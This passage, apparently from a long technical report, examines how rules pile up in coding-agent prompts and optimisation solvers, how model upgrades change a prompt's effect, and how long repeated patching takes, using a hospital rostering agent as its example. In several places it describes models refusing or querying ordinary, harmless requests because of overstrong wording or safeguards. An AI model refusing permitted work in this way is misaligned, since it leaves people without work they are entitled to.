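*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 context files and found that they change through small, frequent additions rather than deletions. Chakrabarti took his list of repositories from this study, so it is not fully independent support for his account.

Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) found something similar in an earlier study, *Prompting in the Wild*, which analysed 1,262 changes to prompts in the code of 243 projects, up to August 2024. Developers mostly added to their prompts or modified them, and mentioned only 21.9% of the changes in their commit messages. In *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?*, Voria, Cannavale and colleagues (2026) set out a plan to classify edits to context files as corrections or enhancements, also drawing on the *Agent READMEs* repositories. They have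 not yet published results.

Companies that sell coding agents delete much more. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, ran 1,886 releases of five agents and recorded the first request each sent to its language model. This request includes the system prompt, other instructions and the definitions of the agent's tools. Between the first and last releases, the request grew 7.8 times in Codex, 4.5 times in Qwen Code, 2.3 times in Claude Code and 1.4 times in Gemini CLI, but shrank by almost a quarter in OpenCode.

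Excluding the tool definitions, the five companies added 306,176 characters in whole segments, mostly sentences, and removed 263,685, or 86 for every 100 added. So instructions don't have to pile up. The deletions tended to come in bursts, and five to ten releases accounted for half of all the edits to each agent's requests. Large companies presumably also have more staff and better tests than most owners of a context file.

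### Lost reasons

Paixão and colleagues also looked for the reasons behind changes to the four agents whose code is public. Of 496 sets of changes, 48% came with a reason for the new instructions themselves, 42% came with a reason only for related code, such as a new feature, and 10% had none. Only 7% of changes made through a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can review before it takes effect, lacked a reason, compared with 38% of other changes. Review may prompt people to write their reasons down, though developers may also send their more important changes for review.

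Without such records, later readers have to guess why a rule was added. *Weird system prompt artefacts*, an essay from the software company nilenso, tries to explain odd lines in the prompts of coding agents. Codex's prompt tells the model to use the tool `apply_patch` and "NEVER try applypatch or apply-patch". The essay suggests that the model may have learned the wrong names during training, from an older version of the tool. If so, the line could be deleted once a new model no longer makes the mistake, but if the cause is something else, it may have to stay. OpenAI may well know the cause, but readers can't tell from the line alone.

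Chakrabarti found that only 0.9% of instructions in context files contained a phrase such as "because" or "so that". Files with at least one such phrase had a third fewer rewrites after he allowed for file size and age. Careful teams may be more likely to give reasons and to avoid rewrites, so this doesn't show that giving reasons reduced rewrites.

### What long instruction sets cost

A long prompt costs money because the agent sends it again with every call to the language model. In the study by Paixão and colleagues, the agents' first requests ranged from about 29,000 characters for OpenCode to 125,000 for Qwen Code by August 2026. The agents, rather than the users, supplied almost all of this text.

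Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of growth improves results. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, they ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code on the same 50 software problems, using the same language model each time. The releases solved between 23% and 39% of the problems, with no significant improvement over time, while the number of tokens used nearly doubled. With only 50 problems, the study could easily have missed an improvement of a few percentage points.

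Longer instructions explain only a small part of the extra cost. The first request grew by about 8% over the releases tested, and the number of calls to the model rose by 18%. Each call repeats the conversation so far, so 18% more calls could raise the total cost by about 39% (1.18² ≈ 1.39). Even with the longer first request, the total would be roughly 1.5 times the original (1.39 × 1.08). Longer results from tools, or a few very long runs, presumably account for the rest of the increase.

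One release removed 817 lines of unused code, and token use fell by 13%. Across all releases, larger deletions tended to go with lower token use, but this is only a correlation, and the developers mostly deleted program code.

There is less evidence that accumulated instructions make agents fail more often:

- In *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), Claude Code passed 29.3% of one set of tasks when it had only the skills relevant to each task, and 30.2% when it had all the skills accumulated up to that point. Agents normally load skills on demand, so this says little about rules that are always in the prompt.
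- Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven language models in three coding agents, one of them the deliberately minimal mini-SWE-agent. No agent did best with every model, and switching agents usually changed about as many results as running the same agent again. Costs differed by less than 10% with some models and by a factor of three or four with others.

These results fit the earlier finding that revisions to a Skill did not measurably weaken its unchanged rules. Length can still matter, since filling three quarters of a model's context window reduced the effect of a new rule, but the ward's 77 sentences fill far less of the window. The main burden would be the time spent checking them, because they make 2,926 pairs that might conflict.

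### Obsolete constraints in solver models

A solver model can also accumulate rules that nobody needs. Suppose the ward finally adopts the 11-hour rest requirement. For nights, it adds

x[i,t,night] + x[i,t+1,early] + x[i,t+1,late] ≤ 1

for every nurse and day. A variable can't be negative, so if all three add up to at most 1, the first two do as well. The old rest rule, x[i,t,night] + x[i,t+1,early] ≤ 1, is therefore redundant in every month, whatever the data. Deleting it changes neither the set of feasible rosters nor the lowest cost, though it may change the solving time or which of several equally cheap rosters the solver returns.

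When the algebra is less obvious, the ward can remove the constraint and have the solver maximise the constraint's left side under the remaining rules. If the maximum is within the limit, the constraint is redundant for that month's data. Constraints can overlap, as sentences in a prompt can, and if two are identical, each is redundant only while the other remains. The ward therefore has to repeat the test after each deletion, but each completed test gives a definite answer.

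There is no such proof for the agent's prompt. If the ward adds the sentence "Every nurse must have at least 11 hours between shifts", the old sentence about night shifts becomes logically redundant. It may still help, because it names the forbidden pair of shifts directly, while the agent must work out the hours to apply the new one. Only testing can show whether the old sentence still has an effect.

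An obsolete constraint can still restrict the solver. The ward's rest rule, for example, still blocks early shifts after on-call nights. But the ward can calculate how much such a rule worsens the schedule, which gives the manager a reason to investigate it that she wouldn't have with an old sentence in a prompt.

She can't tell from the price whether the rule is safe to delete. A rule that costs €1,000 a month may be a leftover or a legal requirement. A rule's purpose is even harder to work out from an inequality than from an English sentence, so the ward needs to record reasons in its solver model too. It also needs to be careful with rules that have no cost in any stored month, because they might matter only in a month like August.

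There is little evidence on how often solver models contain obsolete constraints. The studies of growth cited above cover only instructions for language models, so they can't show whether constraints pile up at a similar rate. The closest cases are Cornell's extra exam slots and the constraints that Netherlands Railways considered loosening. People still knew the purpose of those rules, so neither case shows what an organisation saves by removing a constraint whose purpose everyone has forgotten.

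## When the solver or the language model underneath is replaced

Suppose the company behind the ward's solver releases a new version, and a month later the supplier of the agent's language model withdraws the version the agent uses. The ward does not change its rest inequality or the sentence about night shifts in the agent's prompt.

The inequality, x[i,t,night] + x[i,t+1,early] ≤ 1, refers only to nurses, days and shifts, so the feasible rosters and the lowest cost are the same whichever solver the ward uses. The effect of the sentence in the prompt depends on the language model. In the invented figures used so far, it cut approvals of bad swaps from 70% to 2%. With a new model, it might cut them only from 4% to 1%.

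### What a solver upgrade can change

A correct solver still enforces the rest rule after an upgrade, but almost everything else about the result can change.

People usually upgrade a solver for speed, but a new version can be slower on a particular model. Solving times also depend on the random seed, so the ward should run several stored months with several seeds on both versions before deciding which is faster.

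The new version may also choose a different roster, even when only one has the lowest cost. If the ward lets the solver stop once it is within 5% of the lowest possible cost, roster D at 106 and roster E at 110 are both acceptable, and an upgrade could make the solver return one instead of the other. Nurses who have already seen next month's roster would notice the change. The ward can avoid this by limiting changes to a published roster, as the Coast Guard researchers did.

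Tolerances are more dangerous, because an upgrade can expose an error already in the model. In the on-call example, the old version might always have returned a z of exactly 0, while the new one returns 0.000001, which is enough to switch off the rest rule. The oversized constant is at fault, but the first bad roster would appear just after the upgrade.

Solvers also have bugs. The ward can find some of them by solving its stored months with both the old and new versions. Suppose the old version reports that the lowest possible cost for a month is 110, and the new one returns a roster costing 106. The ward checks that roster against the constraints. If it satisfies them all, the old version was wrong about the minimum. If it doesn't, the new version has accepted an illegal roster. The same check works when one version returns a roster for August and the other reports that none is feasible.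 It won't catch an error that both versions share.

Switching to a different company's solver adds one more risk, because somebody may have to rewrite the model in another format and could mistype a rule. Testing the new model against Amal's March roster would reveal the mistake if it affected the pair of shifts she worked.

### When the original fault has gone

The language model is harder to replace. The new model may lack the fault that a patch was meant to correct. It may apply the patch too strongly or ignore it, or the patch may clash with its default behavior. Vendors' guides contain examples of each.

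Claude Code's system prompt used to include an instruction to "default to writing no comments" in code. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), older models often wrote incorrect comments, so the company accepted that the rule would sometimes be wrong, for example when complicated code needed a long explanation. Newer models handle comments well without the rule, and Anthropic has replaced it with an instruction to write code that "reads like the surrounding code", including in how many comments it has.

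If the replacement doesn't have the fault that a patch was written to fix, the patch has only side effects. Ordinary tests can't detect this. A test for bad comments passes with or without the old rule in the prompt, so someone has to remove the rule and compare how the agent behaves.

For Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt and found no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* compared captured prompts and found that, with Claude Opus 4.8, the prompt shrank from 2,686 words to 830 with the memory feature on (69%) and to 514 with it off (81%).

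Some of the removed text was still useful, and Anthropic moved the instructions on code review and verification into skills that the agent loads when it needs them. The company doesn't publish the evaluations. Its internal tests didn't at first detect the harm from Claude Code's 25-word limit, so they could have missed a small loss here too. Still, if most of the removed lines had been essential for coding, removing them together should have caused a visible drop in performance.

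Instructions to check work have also gone out of date. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* explains that this model verifies its own work without being asked. An old line such as "use a subagent to verify" (a second agent that the first one starts) makes it check too much. According to the guide, removing the line saves tokens without reducing quality.

### When the new model applies a rule too strongly

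Developers often write a rule more forcefully than they mean it because a weaker version didn't work. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* describes prompts that say "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when...", which developers wrote for models that used their tools too rarely. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt and may use the tool when it isn't needed. The suggested fix is to write "Use this tool when..." instead.

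In 2025, Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a prompt that worked with older models but caused problems with GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* draws on Cursor's experience. The prompt told the agent to be thorough when gathering information, but GPT-5 already did this readily and now repeated searches unnecessarily, PromptHub recounts. Cursor softened the wording and removed the prefix "maximize_" from the name of that part of the prompt. According to The Decoder, GPT-5 then became better at choosing between searching and relying on its internal knowledge.

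A rule can also become too strong because the new model follows it more exactly. For example, a team might tell its AI code reviewer to "be conservative" because it raises too many false alarms. Anthropic warns that a reviewer using Claude Opus 5 may take this literally and report fewer real bugs. The company recommends asking for every finding and filtering the list in a separate step.

The ward's sentence begins with "never". If the manager had added "under any circumstances" after the old model failed a few times, a new model might refuse any swap that mentions a night shift.

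### When the new model ignores a rule

Current Claude models can reason before they answer, which takes time and costs money. For developers who want less reasoning, Anthropic suggests a prompt that tells the model to respond directly when in doubt. In the company's tests, a similar instruction didn't stop Claude Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort and above. Effort is a setting that controls how much work the model puts into an answer, and Anthropic recommends lowering it instead. A team that had relied on the prompt would therefore have to change the effort setting when it switched to Fable 5.2.

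A model that follows instructions more literally can seem to disobey them. Anthropic lists literal instruction following among the points to consider when prompting Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. The ward's sentence doesn't clearly cover a nurse with a Tuesday early shift who takes over a colleague's Monday night. The old model may have refused such swaps anyway. A more literal model might approve them, and the ward would think its rule had stopped working.

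The ward gets no warning when a model ignores an instruction, but a developer who relied on prefilling, which means writing the first words of Claude's reply, finds out immediately that it no longer works. From the Claude 4.6 models onward, a request that uses prefilling returns an error message. Developers had used it to force a particular format or avoid unnecessary refusals, among other things.

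### When a rule clashes with a new default

Asking a model to write out its reasoning used to be a common way to improve its answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* still recommends encouraging that model to outline its steps when its reasoning is switched off. But Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that telling the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in a reply can trigger a refusal, because the system has safeguards against extracting it.

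Suppose the ward had told its agent to write out all its reasoning before every decision so a manager could check it. If the ward then switched the agent to Fable 5, it might decline some ordinary swap requests. The ward could instead ask for a short explanation of the decision, as Anthropic advises for Opus 5.

The same old instruction can need opposite treatment on two models, even from the same company:

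| Old instruction | A model it suits | A model it doesn't suit |
|---|---|---|
| Use subagents to verify your work | Claude Fable 5, on long tasks | Claude Opus 5, which already verifies its work |
| Keep updates between tool calls brief | Claude Opus 5, which tends to narrate | Claude Fable 5.1, which writes few updates |
| Write out your reasoning | GPT-5.4 with reasoning off | Claude Fable 5, which may refuse |

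On Fable 5.1, Claude Code's old 25-word limit would have suppressed text that was already scarce.

### How much of an old prompt still works

These guides show that each kind of failure happens, but not how often. They seldom give figures, and because they are meant to list problems, they leave out the prompts that needed no changes.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.1* says that the model works well "out of the box for most applications", and Anthropic says the same of Opus 5 with prompts written for Opus 4.8. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* tells developers to treat GPT-5.5 as a new family of models rather than a direct replacement for GPT-5.4. OpenAI documentation reproduced by gu-log (2026) warns that old prompts often specify the process in too much detail, which can lead to "overly mechanical answers".

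Researchers have tried to measure such changes since 2023. In the best-known early case, described in Data Science Dojo's *Prompt drift*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions about prime numbers, and accuracy fell from 84% to 51%.

The first version of the paper tested only prime numbers, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that such a test can't distinguish a loss of skill from a change in the model's usual answer. The figures above come from a later version with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, but 51% is still about what a model would score by giving the same answer every time. The paper also counted code as a failure if it didn't run exactly as written, and the June version of GPT-4 had started putting formatting marks around its code. These results show that GPT-4's behaviour had changed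 enough to break a customer's program that ran the code directly, but not that GPT-4 had become less capable.

Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, tested whether common prompting techniques keep working from one model to the next. They took three pairs of older and newer models and gave each model the same programming tasks, first with a plain prompt and then with one of four additions:

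- Two worked examples.
- An instruction to explain the answer step by step.
- Examples of correct reasoning together with examples of wrong reasoning.
- An instruction to write the reasoning steps as code.

Each model attempted every task three times. The researchers excluded tasks with unusable replies, which left 195. With the plain prompt, the models solved between 68 and 83 of these on average. The table shows the change in the number solved with each addition, calculated from the published counts. The first number in each cell is for the older model.

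| Addition to the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo, then GPT-4o | Qwen2, then Qwen2.5 | Mistral 7B, then Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | +8.3, then +2.3 | −4.0, then +1.7 | +7.3, then +9.3 |
| Step-by-step explanation | −1.0, then −1.7 | −2.3, then −1.0 | +6.7, then −3.0 |
| Right and wrong reasoning | +6.7, then +7.7 | −3.7, then +4.7 | +4.3, then +9.7 |
| Reasoning as code | −6.0, then −2.7 | +0.3, then −1.3 | +5.3, then −3.3 |

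Rudyk and colleagues conclude that how a prompt's effectiveness changes with newer models depends on the model family, and that newer GPT models need such prompting techniques less. The worked examples fit the conclusion about GPT models, since they helped GPT-4o much less than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the examples of right and wrong reasoning helped GPT-4o slightly more.

These differences are all small, and the paper reports no significance tests. If changing a prompt makes 20 of the 195 tasks change outcome at random, the net change has a standard deviation of about √20 ≈ 4.5 tasks, and the difference between the net changes on two models has a standard deviation of about √40 ≈ 6.3 tasks. Even the largest shift in the table, 9.7 tasks for step-by-step explanations on the Mistral models, could then be chance. Attempting each task three times doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because the researchers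 used a low temperature and the results were nearly the same each time. The models are also old, and Mistral Large is so much bigger than Mistral 7B that switching from one to the other isn't really an update.

The study also repeated part of an earlier experiment by Khojah and colleagues, using GPT-4o with three of the same prompting techniques. On the same 195 tasks, scores averaged 6.5 percentage points lower than in the original, or about 13 tasks, a larger difference than any effect in the table. The paper doesn't identify the cause. Replies were limited to 1,024 tokens, and the version of GPT-4o may have been different. If the ward compares this month's results for a new prompt with last year's results for the old one, a difference like this could completely hide the prompt's effect.

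### Which patches are likely to survive

In the Skill study, older and newer models gained about equally from added rules. The rules that helped most supplied missing information, and a better model still can't guess where an organisation keeps its files. The advice to delete most of an old prompt concerns a different kind of text, so it doesn't conflict with this result.

Vendors now tell developers to remove certain lines from their prompts. Many of these lines corrected a model's habits, such as writing bad comments, using tools too rarely or failing to check its work. OpenAI's ban on goblins is another such line. The next model may lack the habit that a line corrects, or have the opposite one. Anthropic advises users to fill their CLAUDE.md files mainly with the peculiarities of their project and to leave out what the model can find on its own.

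The ward could label each sentence in its prompt as a fact about the ward or a correction of the model. "The night shift ends at 07:00" is a fact and will be just as useful to the next model. "Do not give in when a nurse insists" is a correction, which the ward should retest whenever the model is updated. The sentence banning certain night-shift swaps is partly both. The ban is the ward's policy, but a new model might work out from the shift times that those swaps are unsafe.

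### Keeping the old model

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to keep the old model. Many suppliers let customers pin a version, which means requesting a specific release by name instead of the newest one. The identifier `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, for example, contains the release date, 29 September 2025.

Pinning only postpones the change. Little more than a year after that date, Anthropic now marks Claude Sonnet 4.5 as deprecated, the usual step before a supplier withdraws a model. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, points out that developers have no control over the timetables that suppliers of cloud-hosted models set. A ward that stays on Sonnet 4.5 until it is withdrawn and then moves to Sonnet 5.5 skips Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5. It then has to deal with all the changes in behaviour since Sonnet 4.5 at once,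 probably against a deadline.

Some model names don't contain a date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's default version as `gpt-6-astra`. OpenAI may keep that version fixed, but a customer can't tell that from the name.

A pinned model's answers can also change because of the software that runs it. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of a faulty update to that software that made some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours in August 2025. Some users also had problems with tool calls. Pinning Opus 4.1 would not have protected a customer from this. The ward therefore needs to rerun some of its tests regularly, even when neither the prompt nor the model's name has changed.

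The ward can usually keep an old solver for much longer, because the program runs on its own computer. This advantage comes from having a copy, so an organisation that downloads an open-weight model has it too, as long as it can maintain the hardware and software. But keeping the old model means doing without later improvements.

### Writing a prompt for each model

Anthropic now restricts changes meant for one model to that model, and its published advice is increasingly model-specific. Its best-practices guide covers 16 current models and links to nine guides for particular models. When the guide names a model in describing a technique, it advises developers to "treat it as measured on that model" and to test the technique before using it on another.

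The guide's instructions on medicine differ from model to model. They are for applications whose users might ask about a child's dose of an over-the-counter medicine. They aim to have Claude take the dose from the product's label instead of from memory. A solver would need only one version of such a rule, but Anthropic provides several and asks developers to copy the one for their model exactly. Some versions forbid any figure that comes from memory or is calculated from the child's weight. One adds that adults who ask about their own medicine should still get the standard dose, presumably because the rest of the text had made that model too cautious with adults.

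Keeping a separate prompt for each model multiplies the amount of testing. Removing each of 20 sentences in turn takes 10,500 runs for every new model, which cost about $315 at $0.03 per run and $52,500 at $5 per run.

An organisation also doesn't always know which model will receive its instructions. A project's context file guides the agents of everyone who works on the project, and those agents may run on different models. A post archived by the newsletter The Code warns that guidance which helps OpenAI's Sol and Luna models may constrain GPT-6 Astra too much. A single user's session can also switch models. The Product Compass reports that Fable 5's safeguards pass about 5% of sessions to Opus 4.8, and that people working in healthcare should expect this occasionally. So a prompt written for Fable 5 may also have to work on Opus 4.8.

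### Starting again from a short prompt

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends starting with the smallest prompt that still makes the product do what it must, then adjusting it. This avoids having to test each old sentence and removes corrections for faults nobody remembers.

Some of the deleted sentences may have prevented rare failures. In Chakrabarti's study, maintainers sometimes restored instructions that a rewrite had cut. Requests for night-then-early swaps are so rare on the ward that a new prompt could seem to work for weeks without the sentence that prevents those swaps.

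The ward can reduce the risk if it has stored its past failures. It removes all the sentences in the prompt that correct the old model's habits, then runs each stored case several times. If every case still passes often enough, those sentences can stay out. If Ben's swap fails again, the ward puts half of them back and repeats the test to see which half contains the one it needs. If only one of 20 sentences is needed, this takes about five rounds. It takes longer if two sentences do the same job or only work together.

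Legal requirements and the ward's policies should stay in the prompt whatever the tests show, since a few dozen successful runs can't prove that a new model will always follow them.

### Changing the model and the prompt separately

Companies often change the model and its prompt together. Claude Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April 2026 with a new system prompt for Anthropic's chat application (Willison, 2026, *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*). Claude Code's 25-word limit arrived the same day. A user who found the new model better or worse was comparing two combinations of model and prompt.

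Data Science Dojo advises teams to keep separate records of prompt versions and model versions, so that they can tell which one changed when the agent's behaviour does. The ward can go further and test all four combinations of old and new model, with and without its sentence. These figures are invented, except that the ones for the old model repeat the earlier example:

| Model | Sentence in the prompt? | Bad swaps approved | Harmless swaps refused or queried |
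|---|---|---|---|
| Old | No | 70% | 3% |
| Old | Yes | 2% | 5% |
| New | No | 4% | 2% |
| New | Yes | 1% | 12% |

If the ward changed the model but kept the sentence, the number of harmless swaps refused or queried would rise from about 50 a year to about 119, and the ward would probably blame the new model. If it also deleted the sentence, the number would be only about 20. The new model would then approve about 0.4 bad swaps a year, up from 0.2 under the old arrangement but still within the ward's limit of one per thousand approved swaps. Deleting the sentence is therefore reasonable with the new model, although it would have been a serious mistake with the old one.

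Such a comparison needs about 245 harmless swaps per version to distinguish 5% from 12%, and about 420 bad swaps per version to distinguish 4% from 1%, by the formula for comparing two pass rates. The ward gets only ten bad requests a year, so it would have to write most of its test cases itself. It also has to finish the comparison before the supplier withdraws the old model, because after that nobody can run the first two rows.

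If the ward deletes the sentence, it should keep Ben's request in its regression suite and the old wording in its records, because the new model will eventually be withdrawn too, and its successor may approve the same swap.

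## Whether repeated fixing comes to an end

The ward's model for a 30-day month has 1,800 yes-or-no variables, so there are 2^1,800 ways to fill in a roster, a number with 542 digits. Because that number is finite, we can prove that the solver's repair loop stops. Suppose the month's data stays the same and the ward shows each roster to the staff. Whenever they object, the ward adds a hard constraint that excludes at least that roster. Unlike a soft constraint, a hard constraint guarantees that the roster can't return, so each round leaves fewer rosters. Eventually the staff accept one, or the solver reports that none is left.

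If no roster is left, either no acceptable roster ever existed or one of the constraints was too broad. The proof guarantees that repeated fixing ends, but not that it ends with an acceptable roster.

The end may also be absurdly far away. Suppose a night shift followed by an early shift is the only fault the model still allows. The number of patches then depends on how much each one excludes:

| What the ward adds after each objection | Most patches it could need |
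|---|---|
| A ban on that one roster | One for every faulty roster (2,016 even in Google's small tutorial) |
| The inequality for that nurse and that pair of days | 580 |
| The rest rule for all nurses and days | 1 |

If each patch covers a whole class of faults, the ward needs at most one patch for each class that the staff object to. The basketball schedulers still went through many rounds, partly because the requests kept changing, whereas the proof assumes that they stay the same.

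### Solvers that add their own constraints

Solvers run the same process internally. A model that plans delivery routes has to forbid loops that never visit the depot. With 50 customers, this takes a constraint for nearly every possible group of customers, which is about 2^50 (a million billion) constraints. The solver therefore starts without them. It finds the cheapest routes, looks for a forbidden loop, adds the constraint that excludes it and solves again. The process must stop because the number of groups is finite, and it usually stops after adding a tiny fraction of the constraints.

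Cutting-plane methods use the loop to rule out fractional plans. Suppose a nurse may work at most one of three shifts, written as the constraints x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1 and x₁ + x₃ ≤ 1. If the solver ignores the requirement for whole numbers, she can work half of each shift, or 1.5 shifts in total. Adding the three constraints and halving the result gives x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1.5. The sum must be a whole number, so it can be at most 1. This new constraint, called a cut, excludes the plan with half shifts but no valid roster. In 1958 the mathematician Ralph Gomory showed that choosing such cuts systematically leads to the best whole-number plan in finitely many rounds, assuming that every variable is a whole number and that the possible values are limited.

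The loop may never end when variables can take fractional values. Suppose a solver that handles only linear constraints has to maximise x subject to x² ≤ 2. It starts with x ≤ 2 and returns 2, which violates x² ≤ 2. Replacing the curve with its tangent at that point gives the cut x ≤ 1.5. Later cuts lower the limit to about 1.4167, then to 1.414216, approaching √2. Each cut excludes the last wrong answer but leaves infinitely many others. The loop stops after four cuts only because the solver accepts violations of up to 0.000001.

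Computer scientists also use this loop to write programs automatically, and call it counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. One component proposes a program, and another searches for an input on which it fails. That input, the counterexample, joins a list, and the next program has to handle every input on the list. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) proves termination the same way as for the ward, by showing that every round excludes at least one candidate. The number of inputs sets a second limit. *Using Program Synthesis for Program Analysis* (2015) points out that if only |X| inputs exist, the loop runs at most |X| times, because by then all of them are on the list. The ward's limit of 580 patches is of this second kind.

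The loop may never find a correct program if there are infinitely many candidates, according to *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014). The same paper proves that always choosing the smallest counterexample doesn't let the loop solve any additional problems. The loop can be slow even with finitely many candidates, according to *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015).

These proofs assume a checker that finds a counterexample whenever one exists. On the ward, the staff do the checking, and they may overlook a problem and accept the roster.

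### How many examples are enough

A hospital may only need to make new failures rare, not rule out every one. Suppose it has to set the daily nursing hours for each of its ten wards. It looks at N past days and gives each ward just enough hours for its busiest day, which is the fewest hours that would have covered all N days. It then wants to know how likely a new day is to overload at least one ward.

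If the days are independent and come from the same distribution, each of the N + 1 days, including the new one, is equally likely to be a given ward's busiest. The new day therefore has a 1/(N + 1) chance of setting a record for that ward, and at most a 10/(N + 1) chance of setting one for at least one of the ten wards. With 953 past days, this upper bound is about 1%.

This is an average, and the hospital might have happened to look at 953 unusually quiet days. The scenario approach, developed by the engineer Marco Campi and colleagues, limits that risk too. For a problem with d variables, it requires

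N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

randomly drawn constraints, in the form that *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) gives. Here ε is the highest acceptable chance that a new constraint breaks the plan, and β is the chance that the draw was so unrepresentative that the true figure is above ε. With d = 10, ε = 0.05 and β = one in a million, N is 40 × (13.82 + 10), or 953 after rounding up. Reducing β to one in a billion raises N only to 1,229, but halving ε doubles it.

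The formula applies to convex problems, in which any mixture of two allowed plans is also allowed and the cost has a similar property. Such a problem has at most d constraints whose individual removal would improve the solution, as *Stable and Robust LQR Design via Scenario Approach* (2020) explains. In the hospital example, these are the wards' busiest days, at most ten in all. The plan fails a new constraint only if that constraint would have been one of these few, so by the same argument the average chance of failure is at most d/(N + 1).

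If the hospital had chosen the hours without looking at the data, 270 days without an overload would support the same claim, because 0.95²⁷⁰ is just under one in a million. The hospital needs many more days because it chose the hours to fit the same days it then used as evidence. The same problem arises when someone edits a prompt until it passes a set of stored cases.

### Where the guarantee fails

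The set of possible rosters isn't convex, because a mixture of two rosters would contain half shifts. With yes-or-no variables, more than d constraints can affect the solution. For example, two such variables allow four plans. If three constraints each exclude a different one of the three cheapest plans, removing any of these constraints makes a cheaper plan available, so all three affect the solution. With ten variables, up to 1,023 constraints can affect the solution, and a limit of 1,023/954 on a probability is useless because it is greater than 1.

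Counting the possible rosters gives a substitute bound. If a roster has more than a 5% chance of violating a random constraint, its chance of satisfying N such constraints is at most 0.95^N. There are 2^1,800 rosters, so the chance that any roster this bad satisfies all N constraints is at most 2^1,800 × 0.95^N, which falls below one in a million once N reaches about 24,600. At one new constraint a month, the ward would need about 2,050 years to learn that many.

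The random draw is a bigger problem, because the ward learns its constraints from complaints. The ward needs to add only the constraints that the current roster breaks, as long as somebody has checked the roster against all N random ones. But if the constraints come from complaints, the guarantee covers only the kinds of failure that people report. If nobody ever complains about a late shift followed by an early one, the guarantee doesn't cover that fault, however many other complaints the ward receives.

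Conditions also have to stay the same. The 953 days cover about two years and seven months, so they include at most three winters, and the days within a single flu epidemic aren't independent. If the hospital opens a new clinic, the earlier data no longer show what demand to expect.

Finally, some plan must satisfy all the constraints. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) assumes this, and also assumes that the best solution is unique. No roster could satisfy all of the ward's August rules.

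### Counting the patches to a prompt

There is no such proof for an agent, because an edit to its prompt excludes nothing permanently. An idealised count still shows what the outcome depends on. Suppose an agent has n known failures, and each patch removes one but creates r new ones on average. The first n patches create rn new failures, the patches for those create r²n, and so on. When r is below 1, the total number of patches is

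n + rn + r²n + … = n/(1 − r).

If each patch fixes one failure and causes r new ones on average, clearing 20 failures takes an average of about 29 patches when r is 0.3, 100 when r is 0.8, and 200 when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the list of failures doesn't shrink on average, and the expected number of patches is infinite.

Many patches also fail to fix their target failure. If a patch works with probability s and introduces r new failures on average, the list of failures shrinks by an average of s − r per patch, and clearing n failures takes an expected n/(s − r) patches. With s at 0.7 and r at 0.3, 20 failures take about 50 patches. If r rises to 0.7, the expected number of patches is no longer finite.

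Repairs to a solver model also lead to new failures, as when roster B replaced roster A. But with hard constraints and fixed data, the faulty rosters eventually run out, so r can't stay high forever, whereas nothing forces r down when the repairs are edits to a prompt.

Nobody seems to have measured r for individual prompt patches. The closest figures come from larger revisions, in the two *Trace2Skill* rounds described earlier. For every task the edits fixed, they broke 0.37 tasks in one round and 1.8 in the other, though in both rounds some tasks probably changed result by chance.

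Repairs to ordinary software have been studied for longer. The blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes an estimate by the software researcher Capers Jones that about 7% of repairs contain a new defect, and more than 20% in very complex and badly structured programs. If each faulty repair adds one defect, fixing 20 failures takes about 22 patches at a rate of 7% and 25 at 20%. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, describes fixes for one regression that introduced another, which is the case the r² term represents.

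Coding agents may have a higher rate. In *TDAD* (2026), 26 of the 86 patches that an agent wrote (30.2%) broke at least one test that had passed before. The patches broke 562 tests in total, an average of 6.5 per patch, because one bad patch can break hundreds. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten models chains of requests to change the same software. Regressions made up 44% of the first failures in a chain and 19% of later ones, though a language model assigned these labels. These percentages are shares of failures, so they can't be converted into r. Both studies concern program code rather than prompts.

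### Ten rounds of repair

Several experiments in 2026 automated the whole loop of testing and editing prompts. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) ran the loop 42 times on agents' skills, for up to ten rounds per run. In each round, the agent attempted about 40 training tasks, and the same language model then read the results and proposed up to four edits. The software scored the edited skill on a separate validation set and kept the edits unless the score fell.

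Only 55 of the 388 edited versions set a new best validation score, and they became rarer over time:

| Rounds | Versions tested | New best scores | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 84 | 22 | 26% |
| 3–4 | 83 | 16 | 19% |
| 5–6 | 80 | 7 | 9% |
| 7–8 | 74 | 6 | 8% |
| 9–10 | 67 | 4 | 6% |

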